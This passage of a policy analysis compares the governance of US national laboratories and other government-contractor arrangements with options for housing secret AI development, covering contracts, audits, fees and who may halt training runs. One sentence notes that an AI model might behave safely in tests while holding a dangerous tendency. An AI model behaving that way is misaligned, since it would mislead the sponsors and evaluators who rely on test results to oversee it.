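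The laboratories were partly to blame. Glauthier and colleagues found that some had been slow to report problems, hidden their contacts with Congress and quietly started new programs to take areas of work from one another. The department responded with more controls, which gave the laboratories another reason to hide things. A developer used to keeping secrets from competitors could easily start the same cycle with its sponsor.

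### What the reviewers recommended

By 2015, reviewers had studied the laboratories more than 50 times in four decades. The most radical proposal came from the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's 1995 task force, led by Robert Galvin of Motorola. Its members spent ten months studying ten laboratories and invited comments from staff at every level. They concluded that the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories had in practice become government-operated.

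The task force wanted to turn most or all of the laboratories into one or more nonprofit corporations, with trustees appointed by the president. The department would become a customer that paid for results and left the methods to the corporations. Members predicted that the change would make the laboratories 20 to 50 percent more effective, but they got this figure largely by asking people at the laboratories, who had an obvious interest in the answer. Congress did not adopt the plan.

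A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the three weapons laboratories in 2012. It judged their relationship with the NNSA to be broken and recommended written principles on each side's role. It also said that safety and security at the laboratories had improved enough that they no longer needed special attention.

Two years later, a twelve-member panel appointed by Congress reached a similar view of the relationship. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, chaired the panel. According to *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Augustine 2016), it examined thousands of pages of documents and compared the NNSA with organizations that performed well. While the panel was still working, Augustine told Congress that the "NNSA experiment" had failed (Schneider and Jacobson 2014, *Governance Panel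 to Congress*).

The panel made 19 main recommendations. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, lists them, including:

- replace the NNSA with an office that answers clearly to the energy secretary
- pay operators a fixed fee, and reward good work with a longer contract
- cut the number of audits, inspections and formal requests for data
- reduce the number of separate budget lines.

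Mies admitted that little in the report was new, since earlier studies had made many of the same points. He thought Congress had been naive to expect a new agency to solve a cultural problem.

The 2015 commission had the broadest evidence. Its members visited every laboratory and heard from 85 witnesses, as Glauthier and Cohon (2016) told Congress. The commission proposed that each laboratory and the department agree on a yearly operating plan of less than ten pages. The laboratory could then carry out the plan as it saw fit, as long as it obeyed the law and reported openly. The commission also recommended a fixed fee, one office to screen requests for data, and ordinary federal, state and industry standards in place of the department's own.

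The last of these recommendations would do little for a secret AI project, because the commission limited it to unclassified work with no nuclear or other serious hazard. Even the reviewers who most wanted to give the laboratories more freedom expected classified work to stay under special rules.

The NNSA began making changes, and a National Academies panel formed in 2016 to track them. Its first report was *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017). Its final report, in 2020, found that relations between the NNSA and its operators had improved, but staff still complained of burdensome practices.

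These reviewers had different backgrounds and worked over 25 years, so their agreement is good evidence that the burden was real. But they relied mainly on interviews and never measured how much research the controls prevented. The best figures concern safety. Across 13 laboratories, spending on environment, safety and health doubled between 1985 and 1990, while lost workdays, radiation exposure and other signs of trouble stayed the same or got worse. Better reporting of accidents might explain some of that result.

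### Los Alamos gets a new operator

The government can also replace an operator it no longer trusts. The University of California had run Los Alamos for 60 years when the energy secretary announced in 2003 that the next contract would be open to competition. The announcement followed the Wen Ho Lee case, the disappearance of hard drives and a scandal over employees' purchases at the laboratory.

Two teams competed in 2005: Lockheed Martin with the University of Texas, and the University of California with three companies, including the engineering firm Bechtel. The California team won that December and took over in June 2006 as a new company, Los Alamos National Security. The university had earned a fee of roughly $8 million a year. The new company could earn up to $79 million, and good performance could extend its seven-year contract to as long as 20 years.

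Most employees kept their jobs but had to leave the university's employment. They could choose a traditional pension similar to their old one or a plan based on personal savings, while new recruits could get only the savings plan. Many long-serving staff retired before the change. The company had to pay a state tax that had not applied to the university, and this tax and the higher fee left less money for research. More than 400 employees took voluntary severance in the winter of 2007–08, when the laboratory's budget was tight.

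Many scientists blamed the profit-seeking operator for the growing bureaucracy. The National Academies committee disagreed in 2012 and traced most complaints to the laboratory's own procedures or to government policy. A larger fee also did not prevent serious mistakes such as the 2014 waste accident, after which the company lost its chance of a long extension. A developer should not assume that its reputation or a generous fee would protect its authority after a scandal.

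### Why auditors wanted the controls

GAO has reported for more than 30 years that the Energy Department supervises its contractors too little, and its strongest evidence comes from construction. In January 2026 the department and the NNSA were managing 80 large projects at contractor-run sites, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion, according to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*. One of them, a plutonium plant at Savannah River, could cost as much as $25 billion, compared with $10.65 billion, a figure near the top of the cost range approved in 2021. At a uranium plant in Tennessee, the NNSA's own investigation found that weak oversight and unreliable data had delayed the discovery of large overruns.

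A break-in at the same Tennessee site, Y-12, showed the danger of trusting a contractor's own checks. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences and reached the outer wall of a building that stores weapons-grade uranium. Some security cameras had been broken for months. The Energy Department's inspector general found that federal officials had known about the repair backlog but had not stepped in, because they understood their role as "eyes on, hands off". Five months before the break-in, the National Academies committee had said that security at the laboratories needed no special attention.

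Auditors also doubt that the department can judge how well contractors supervise themselves. Each laboratory has a contractor assurance system, a set of internal checks and measurements meant to replace some federal inspections. *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight* (Camden, 2026) reports that the department had no clear criteria for evaluating these systems at nuclear cleanup sites in Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos. Without clear criteria, an official can accept a poor system or reject a good one.

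Like the review panels, GAO has its own leanings. An audit agency gets credit for finding waste and little blame for experiments its recommendations slow down. But the overruns and the break-in did happen, and at sites that already had thousands of rules.

### Does more freedom mean less accountability?

The ten laboratories under the Energy Department's Office of Science suggest that a laboratory can have a good deal of both autonomy and oversight. GAO reported in 2008 that frequent reviews by independent experts had helped the office catch construction problems early, and in 2009 GAO took the office off its list of high-risk programs. In 2011 the department exempted most of the office's projects from its main project management order, but the office kept the reviews and voluntarily followed the order's principles.

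The same office also checked the assurance systems at all ten of its laboratories and set up a single contact point for data requests. At some laboratories with good internal checks, the site office cut its staff by half. E&E News reported that the chairmen of the 2015 commission told Congress that the Office of Science's laboratories tended to have a less "broken" relationship with the department.

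The comparison favors the Office of Science because most of its work is open and involves fewer dangerous materials. Still, its reviewers advised managers but left most decisions to them, whereas approval rules let officials make those decisions themselves. A sponsor can learn nearly as much from a reviewer who has full access but whose approval isn't required. Y-12 shows that such a reviewer must also have the power and the duty to act on a few serious dangers.

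AI work should in one respect be easier to supervise by results than the laboratories' work. Audit officials told the 1995 task force that they concentrated on procedures because the laboratories had little finished product to judge. Without nuclear tests, weapons designers cannot fully demonstrate their work. A sponsor can test a new AI model's abilities within days. But the theft of its weights might go undetected for years, and the model might behave safely in tests despite a dangerous tendency. Sponsors will therefore still want to check security and safety procedures, even if they judge research by its results.

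### What has changed since 2025

In March 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the department to give laboratories more freedom over construction and staffing. The order drew on suggestions from all 17 laboratory directors, according to *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang, 2025). The director of the Jefferson laboratory in Virginia expected to cut the time it takes to bring in key staff by up to 40 percent (Department of Energy, *DOE National Lab and Nuclear Weapons Directors Voice Support*), but nobody has published the actual savings.

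GAO checked what had happened to the construction changes about a year later:

| Part of the department | What it had done by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | Put the formal revision of its project order on hold |
| Office of Science | Let laboratory directors approve the main stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories |
| Office of Nuclear Energy | Gave the Idaho laboratory's director the same power over two projects |
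| NNSA | Gave no such power to directors, but planned to cut some independent reviews |

The NNSA's lawyers advised that these approvals are "inherently governmental", so a contractor's employee cannot give them. The most secure laboratories therefore gained the least authority, even though they are the most likely to host secret AI work. The NNSA is also reducing independent reviews while keeping federal approvals, which is the opposite of what worked at the Office of Science.

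The larger reform came on August 13, 2026, when the department announced a revision of its operating directives, an effort formerly called Project Velocity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) promised researchers more time for science under the same safety and security standards. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reported about 58 revised or cancelled directives, 34 of them in the lab's own contract. The lab still had to rewrite its policies and training materials to match, so its researchers may not have noticed much difference yet.

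In March the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, complained in a letter that it could not tell which safety standards the department planned to review. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organization critical of nuclear weapons, republished an account of the letter. On November 20, lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether contractors had influenced the new rules, and whether the changes would make overruns and injuries harder to detect. In their request, released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, fewer than Berkeley's total.

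So far, the reforms have changed who approves construction at some science laboratories. Their effect on everyday research is unknown, and the department set no targets for judging it. GAO found no specific goals or measures of success for the construction changes either. A future secretary could reverse most of the reforms without asking Congress.

### Could the same thing happen to AI developers?

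AI developers are accepting formal supervisors for the first time. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The parts of this arrangement resemble those at a national laboratory. An internal safety team works like a contractor assurance system, and the outside auditor checks whether the team is effective. The standards for internal controls could become the equivalent of directives if officials lengthen them after every incident. That could happen quickly, since OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026.

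The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies and letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The evaluators would resemble a site office. Managers would keep control of the research if the evaluators only tested models and reported what they found, but would lose some of it if each training run needed an evaluator's approval.

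Government inspectors can work inside a private company without managing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at privately owned power plants since the late 1970s. They can go almost anywhere in the plant and report violations, but the owner's staff run the reactor. The commission moves inspectors to new sites after several years so they don't become too close to the company. Although it leaves day-to-day management to the owners, its rules are strict and expensive to follow.

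A commercial developer is better able to resist new government controls than a laboratory operator. It owns its computers and models, earns money from many customers and pays for extra paperwork itself, so it has a strong reason to object. At a laboratory, the government repays most of the cost of following its rules, and the operator risks its fee if it resists. A developer's secret division working under a cost-reimbursement contract would be in much the same position as the laboratory operator, and should expect the same gradual loss of authority unless its contract makes new controls harder to add.

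### Contract terms that could help

The contract would include a closed list of the directives that apply, and the sponsor could add to it only with the developer's agreement. In an emergency, the sponsor could impose a rule immediately, but it would expire after 90 days unless both sides renewed it. These terms would have stopped the defensive-driving lessons from spreading to every driver, and would have let officials require a logbook on the day the Los Alamos hard drives disappeared.

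The list has to be short at the start, because closing a list of 30,000 requirements would achieve little. It also cannot stop Congress from adding requirements by law, as it did when it imposed polygraph tests on the laboratories. The contract can at least require the sponsor to pay for the cost and delay a new law causes, and let the developer leave if the law fundamentally changes the project.

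A five-year, fixed-fee agreement would protect the developer from losing the project after one bad news story. The sponsor could still end it early for a short list of serious failures, such as hiding a theft of model weights. The record on long contracts is mixed. Pacific Northwest's long-serving operator has one of the better relationships with the department, but the University of California lost its Los Alamos contract despite running the laboratory for 60 years.

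The evidence for a fixed fee is a little better. NASA switched to one at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory around 2009, and staff there told the 2015 commission that it had reduced bureaucracy. The laboratory's director was a member of the commission, so this is not an independent test. A fixed fee would remove a penalty that the department used heavily after the 2014 waste accident. The sponsor could instead respond to poor work by requiring more approvals in the area that failed, then lifting that requirement on an agreed date once the problem is fixed.

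A single lead auditor, a team with the right clearances, would examine the project on an agreed schedule, and the sponsor's other offices would have to use its findings before asking for more. This would reduce the overlapping visits that the 1995 task force described. But no contract can keep out GAO, the inspector general or congressional committees, because their powers come from law. Their staff should get access to the lead auditor's evidence so that they have less to collect again.

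Relying on one auditor is also risky, because that auditor may play down problems, as officials on the Navy's A-12 did. The developer should therefore not choose the auditor or control the auditor's notes, and the lead auditor should change every few years. The contract must also specify how the auditor will judge the developer's internal checks, because GAO criticized the lack of such criteria at the cleanup sites.

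Better contract terms will not guarantee better management. Law360's *GAO Finds Flaws With DOE's Nuclear Cleanup Contract Model* reports that the Energy Department's newer nuclear cleanup contracts have not consistently produced faster work or more reliable costs. A sponsor under political pressure can also reinterpret a clause, and a developer that depends on the sponsor's goodwill may hesitate to sue.

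The two sides should therefore measure the drift from the start. Every three months, the developer could report how many approvals its researchers needed, how long they waited and how many days they spent on audits. The trial on an isolated network would provide the baseline. If waiting times doubled without a new threat to justify the increase, the contract could require the sponsor to remove some approvals or let the developer withdraw with its staff and its own models.

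## Combining the models: four designs worked through

A developer can combine parts of the three models so that its commercial business stays private while its secret work gets classified protection. The terms of the arrangement matter most when something goes wrong, such as when an agency wants to stop a training run or a competitor wins the next contract.

An imaginary company has 1,500 staff, 400 of whom need access to classified information. It earns most of its money by selling a general model to businesses, and some of its investors are foreign. It already has a facility clearance and 30 cleared employees who support government customers. If the other 370 who need access resemble the researchers in the earlier clearance example, about 50 would have final clearances after six months and about 120 after a year.

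The company could set up its secret work in four ways:

- A cleared subsidiary with its own board employs the 400 and works for an agency.
- The company runs a computing site that the government owns, and its staff keep company pay and stock.
- Several developers form a consortium and lend staff to one project under a single government office.
- Developers do the work under government contracts, and FFRDCs inspect it for the government.

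| | Cleared subsidiary | Company-run government site | Consortium | FFRDC oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of the 400 | The subsidiary | The company | The company, which lends them to the project | The company; the centers employ the inspectors |
| Owner of the secret model's weights | The subsidiary, if the contract says so | The company, but only if the contract replaces the standard laboratory terms | The members jointly, with a copy for the government | The company, with a copy for the government |
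| Who can stop a training run | The subsidiary's board; the agency can stop paying | The company or the government's site manager | The government office | The company, or the government on the centers' advice |
| How investors earn money | Shares in the parent | Shares in the company | Shares in each member, plus part of any sales | Profits from models that are safe to sell |
| Who needs a clearance | The subsidiary, its leaders and the 400; perhaps the parent | The company, the 400 and many site workers | Every member company and everyone it lends | The company, the 400 and the inspectors |
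| What could start within six months | A small contract, using the 30 cleared staff in an agency's rooms | Choosing a site and agreeing on terms | A steering committee and unclassified security research | Tests of finished models by an existing center |
| How it ends | The contract expires and staff return to the parent | The company leaves with its staff and weights; the government keeps the computers | Members withdraw or the project reaches its end date | The contracts end one at a time |

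### Control, profit and exit

The subsidiary leaves the most control with the company. An agency that dislikes a training run can cancel its contract, but the board could continue the run with the company's own money unless the contract or a law prevented it. At a government site, the government controls the building and the power supply, so an official can halt a run regardless of the contract's terms on research decisions. The contract should therefore name that official, list the acceptable reasons for halting a run and set a deadline for reviewing the stop.

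A consortium could give the government a formal veto. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board of technical experts for a project under direct government control. Congress would give the board power to approve or reject training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Leaders and technical staff could each call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project could continue only after its staff had made a safety case, an evidence-based argument that continuing was safe enough.

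The board would get reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed any ability listed as dangerous. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A private company could adopt most of these rules without waiting for Congress, but its directors could drop them when a competitor got ahead.

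Investors do best under the two designs that leave them holding ordinary shares in a company with a large commercial business, though they still need the company to keep selling. In a consortium or under FFRDC oversight of a national project, their return depends on which models the government allows to be sold.

The designs also differ in how easily the company can leave. A subsidiary can finish its contract and return its staff to the parent company, but a consortium's jointly trained model is harder to divide. Every member could take a copy of the weights, but each copy would need the same protection as the original. The members should agree before training begins on how to divide the model and who will pay to guard it afterward.

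### A subsidiary: AT&T at Sandia

AT&T, the telephone company, ran Sandia through a subsidiary for 44 years. The University of California had managed the laboratory as a branch of Los Alamos, but its regents thought a university should not do weapons engineering in peacetime. On May 13, 1949, President Truman asked AT&T to take over, as Furman recounts in *Contracting in the National Interest* (1988). AT&T formally accepted on July 1. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, managed Sandia because it was an engineering laboratory, according to Sandia Lab News (2019).

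Western Electric created Sandia Corporation with $1,000, the legal minimum, and put its own executives on the board. The corporation took charge on November 1, less than six months after Truman's letter. It could start quickly because the site and staff were already there. Of its 1,742 employees, only 14 came from AT&T's companies, and most of the others moved from the university's payroll.

AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, insisted that the company take no profit or fee for running Sandia, partly because earning money from weapons could damage its reputation. General James McCormack of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons program, wanted to pay a fee so that the commission could make AT&T pay for blunders. AT&T's negotiator replied that a company working for nothing should have more freedom. The final contract required Sandia to follow "good industrial practice." The government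 agreed to repay nearly all of Sandia's costs and accepted liability for damage caused by the contractor's negligence.

The government owned the buildings and could demand all the records. It decided whether to patent each invention and who would own the patent, though AT&T received a license to use the government's Sandia patents. Until 1983, AT&T could not profit from sales to the laboratory, except sales of communications equipment.

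AT&T thus gave up money in exchange for its managers' freedom, which it could do because it risked so little. The imaginary company would send more than a quarter of its staff. At the pay assumed in the earlier reimbursement example, it would also have to cover about $570 million a year itself. It should copy AT&T's separate board and short contract, but not the ownership terms or the lack of a fee.

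AT&T had another reason to stay on good terms with Washington. In January 1949 the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and Wilson wanted assurance that the Sandia contract would not count against the company in court. Furman, who wrote the history for Sandia, doubts that the lawsuit was AT&T's main motive, and the Justice Department did not drop the case. But the Defense Department became AT&T's ally in its antitrust battles, and a 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. A developer under investigation should expect people to suspect a similar bargain.

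In May 1992 AT&T announced that it would not renew the contract, according to Sandia Lab News (1993). Martin Marietta, which later merged into Lockheed Martin, took over in October 1993. Physics Today (1993) reported that the laboratory's director, Albert Narath, kept his job. Some employee benefits were still under negotiation when Sandia Lab News announced Martin Marietta's selection in July 1993.

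Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* explains that the new operator took over Sandia Corporation itself. Nobody objected, because the corporation owned almost nothing. If an AI subsidiary owned the secret weights, a similar transfer would give them to a competitor. So the contract should let the agency end the work but never take over the subsidiary.

Lockheed Martin did earn a fee for running Sandia. From 2014 it was guaranteed $25 million a year, about 1 percent of a contract worth $2.4 billion a year (Jacobson, *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee*, 2014). The Energy Department's inspector general found that Sandia had used federal contract money to lobby for an extension without competition (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE IG Reveals Sandia Lobbying Efforts for Noncompetitive Contract Extension*, 2015). Lockheed still lost the contract after 23 years,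 and ExchangeMonitor reported that the company did not protest.

For the imaginary company, the most likely failure is that the subsidiary takes too much expertise from the commercial business. The 400 probably include the people who know most about training models, and they cannot tell the other 1,100 what they learn. The first signs would be unanswered questions, late commercial releases and requests to transfer back. The company should count how many results the subsidiary shares with the parent each quarter. If the number falls almost to zero, it should return some of the researchers to commercial work or ask the agency to keep less of the work secret.

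### A government site: the naval reactor laboratories

The Naval Nuclear Laboratory develops reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers at sites that the Energy Department owns and companies have run for decades. According to the Naval Submarine League, one site, Knolls in New York State, began when General Electric agreed to operate the government's plutonium plant at Hanford and the government promised it a nuclear development laboratory in return. An AI developer could similarly offer to run a site the government needs in exchange for electricity and a guarded building.

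Fluor, an engineering company, won the contracts to run the Naval Nuclear Laboratory in 2018 and operates it through a special-purpose subsidiary. The contracts were worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government used every option, according to NAVSEA's *Naval Reactors awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC* (2018). The previous operator, Bechtel, had about three months to hand over the work.

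The Naval Nuclear Laboratory tells job applicants that its workers are employees of Fluor's subsidiary. One recent advertisement offered $51,800 to $77,700 a year. The government required Fluor to take on the entire existing workforce at its current pay, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts.

Fluor earns a fixed fee, which the government sets each year. The contract, the Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, applies a 50 percent discount to the fee from the usual formula. The parent company also guarantees the subsidiary's performance and names an executive whom the department can call about problems.

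Fluor's managers have less freedom than AT&T's had in 1949. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, has its own engineers and closely controls technical decisions. Its director, normally an admiral, serves eight years, long enough to see the results. An AI office with similar expertise could supervise a company well, but it would probably want to approve the design of a training run as well as its safety.

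The naval laboratories show that private employees can do secret work at a government site for decades, but they are weak evidence that such employees can keep startup stock. Workers kept their pay when Fluor replaced Bechtel, whereas a developer's researchers would stop earning its stock if they moved to a new operator. To keep earning it, the 400 would have to leave with the company, and the government would be left with a building and chips that few people knew how to use.

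This would make the government dependent on one supplier. The Navy has faced a milder version of this problem. Only two companies bid in 2018, and by 2019 Fluor was considering selling its government business, according to ExchangeMonitor. Still, the government has been able to replace operators because the workforce stays. A Lockheed Martin unit took over Knolls in 1993, and Bechtel later replaced it, as Defense Daily's *DoE Consolidates Bettis, Knoll Contracts Under Bechtel* reports.

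A sponsor can test its dependence on the company once a year by asking a small government team to restart a training run from the company's written instructions. If the team cannot do it, or if nobody else bids when the contract comes up for renewal, the company can largely dictate its terms. The sponsor could pay a second developer to keep a team trained to use the site's computers, though the first company would then need protection for its methods.

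The government already builds AI computers with private partners. The Department of Energy (2026) lists Lux as a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. A similar deal could provide the machines for a classified site, but it would not settle who owns the models trained on them.

Pay could also divide the staff, since a researcher earning $2.1 million might depend on a government-paid technician who earns less than a tenth of that and works under the same rules. Clearances would create a second division, because uncleared employees could no longer join the most important meetings. Early signs of trouble include complaints about pay and a rising share of technical decisions that uncleared managers must carry out without hearing the reasons. The company should compare resignation rates among the 400 and among everyone else, because an overall average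 could hide a serious loss.

### A consortium: SEMATECH and Operation Warp Speed

SEMATECH began in 1987, when American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan. Fourteen companies paid half of its $200 million yearly budget, and the Pentagon paid the other half, according to the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. The companies set the research agenda. They also lent SEMATECH many of its technical staff, who remained their employees and later returned. SEMATECH shared its results with the members but could not sell chips, so it did not compete with them. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after fiscal 1996.

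The Hamiltonian Journal directly credits SEMATECH with the American chip industry's recovery. That is hard to prove, because Japanese chipmakers also faced new Korean competitors and a trade agreement with the United States. Some members were not convinced either, and Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992.

SEMATECH worked mostly on manufacturing methods and equipment that all its members needed. The closest equivalents in AI are secure chips, protection for weights and tests for dangerous abilities. A leading model is different because it is the product that an AI consortium's members would be competing to sell. The Hamiltonian Journal's own proposal, a National AGI Consortium, stays within this limit. Companies would hold most of the board seats and match federal funding, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. It would fund shared research and help arrange electricity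 and computing, but it could not develop AI products of its own.

Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, is a better precedent for a government that wants a finished product quickly. In 2020 one office, led by former drug executive Moncef Slaoui and Army general Gustave Perna, made separate deals with competing companies, which kept their scientists, managers and shareholders. The government reduced the companies' risk by ordering doses, including 100 million from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Slaoui served as a contractor and kept stock in GSK, his former employer, which critics called a conflict of interest. An AI office that recruited its leader from a developer would face the same complaint.

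Two proposals would use this model for AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* recommends a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge and the president's AI adviser above him. A steering committee of scientists and technologists would plan several parallel projects for six months. The economist Sebastien Laye proposes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the government set goals and tests, coordinate computing and provide security. Advance orders would be harder to write for AI than for vaccines because an agency may not know what it wants from a model until it has seen one, whereas regulators already knew how to test whether a vaccine worked.

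The United States already has a large AI consortium, which links the Genesis Mission to its outside partners. It includes the national laboratories and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. By July 2026 its partners had committed more than $800 million in money, computing, models and expertise, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the 24.

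RTI International, a nonprofit research organization, manages the hub that runs the consortium. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* leaves the division of intellectual property to each project's agreement, so ownership of results can vary. This flexibility helps the program attract companies, but membership does not give the department control over a developer's training runs, and a secret project would need much stricter terms.

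Members of such a project would have good reason to hold back, because each would want to learn its competitors' methods without revealing its own, as the two companies on the Navy's A-12 apparently did. The warning signs are members that lend junior staff, recall their best people after a few months, or send summaries instead of code. The government office could then make members' access to results depend on what they contribute. If that fails, it should switch to separate contracts, which Warp Speed used from the beginning.

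### FFRDCs as overseers of private developers

Harris and Harris would put the Energy Department in charge of a national project, and they think it can sustain larger projects than DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The department could sponsor a group of FFRDCs to oversee the project. The NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and DARPA would support the department. The developers would do the research, and the centers would supply the technical judgment that the department lacks.

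The clearest precedent is the Aerospace Corporation. In the 1950s the Air Force hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the contractors building its first long-range missiles. Other companies objected that a potential competitor could see their work. In 1960 the Air Force set up Aerospace as a nonprofit. Aerospace still runs an FFRDC that checks the designs, tests and launch preparations of military rockets and satellites. Its engineers receive salaries but no company stock. The contractors keep their employees, shareholders and managers, and they take orders from the government, not from Aerospace.

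Independent checks work only if the government pays for enough of them. In 1998 and 1999, after years of cuts to oversight, three Titan IV missions in a row failed. In one, several layers of checks missed a misplaced decimal point in the rocket's software, which left a communications satellite in a useless orbit. A review for the Air Force recommended stronger government oversight.

Under the funding split that Harris and Harris propose, private investors would receive the profits from models that the project could sell safely. If several developers merged, the project could divide those profits in proportion to each company's market value on the day of the merger. If the imaginary company were worth $100 billion and the others $900 billion combined, its investors would get a tenth of the profits.

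This formula is simple, but it would reward a company for having a high share price at the right moment, even if its researchers later contributed little. Harris and Harris also admit the risk that the largest companies would shape the rules in their own favor. They suggest tax breaks to keep investors contributing, and federal money that stays available until the project spends it. Congress rarely grants such money because doing so gives up some of its yearly control. Harris and Harris doubt that Congress would fund the entire project before AI had shown abilities so dangerous that it would be too late to build good security.

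The centers could fail by becoming too close to the developers. Their inspectors would depend on a developer for data and explanations, and might hope to work there for several times their salary. A center whose budget grew with the project would also have a reason not to recommend stopping it. Several signs would appear early:

- Inspectors leave for jobs at the companies they inspect.
- Company executives edit findings before the government sees them.
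- A center repeats the developer's test results and runs few tests of its own.
- Inspectors find serious problems, but no training run ever waits for a fix.

Harris and Harris usefully propose direct channels between government officials and the researchers, so that executives cannot filter bad news. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate the risks from those who manage them. The department could also require inspectors to wait before joining a developer, and pay the centers the same amount whether a training run continues or stops.

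### An order for the imaginary company

The company should begin with the subsidiary and one narrow contract for its 30 cleared employees. An existing FFRDC could test the company's finished models at the same time. Neither step would require the other 370 employees to move, and both would give the company experience with an agency before it risked its main business.

It should move its training to a government site only if protecting the weights there is worth the cost, and only after the contract settles who owns the models. It could join a consortium for shared security research at any point, but it should not put its leading model into one until the members have agreed who may stop a run, who may sell the result and who keeps the weights when the project ends.
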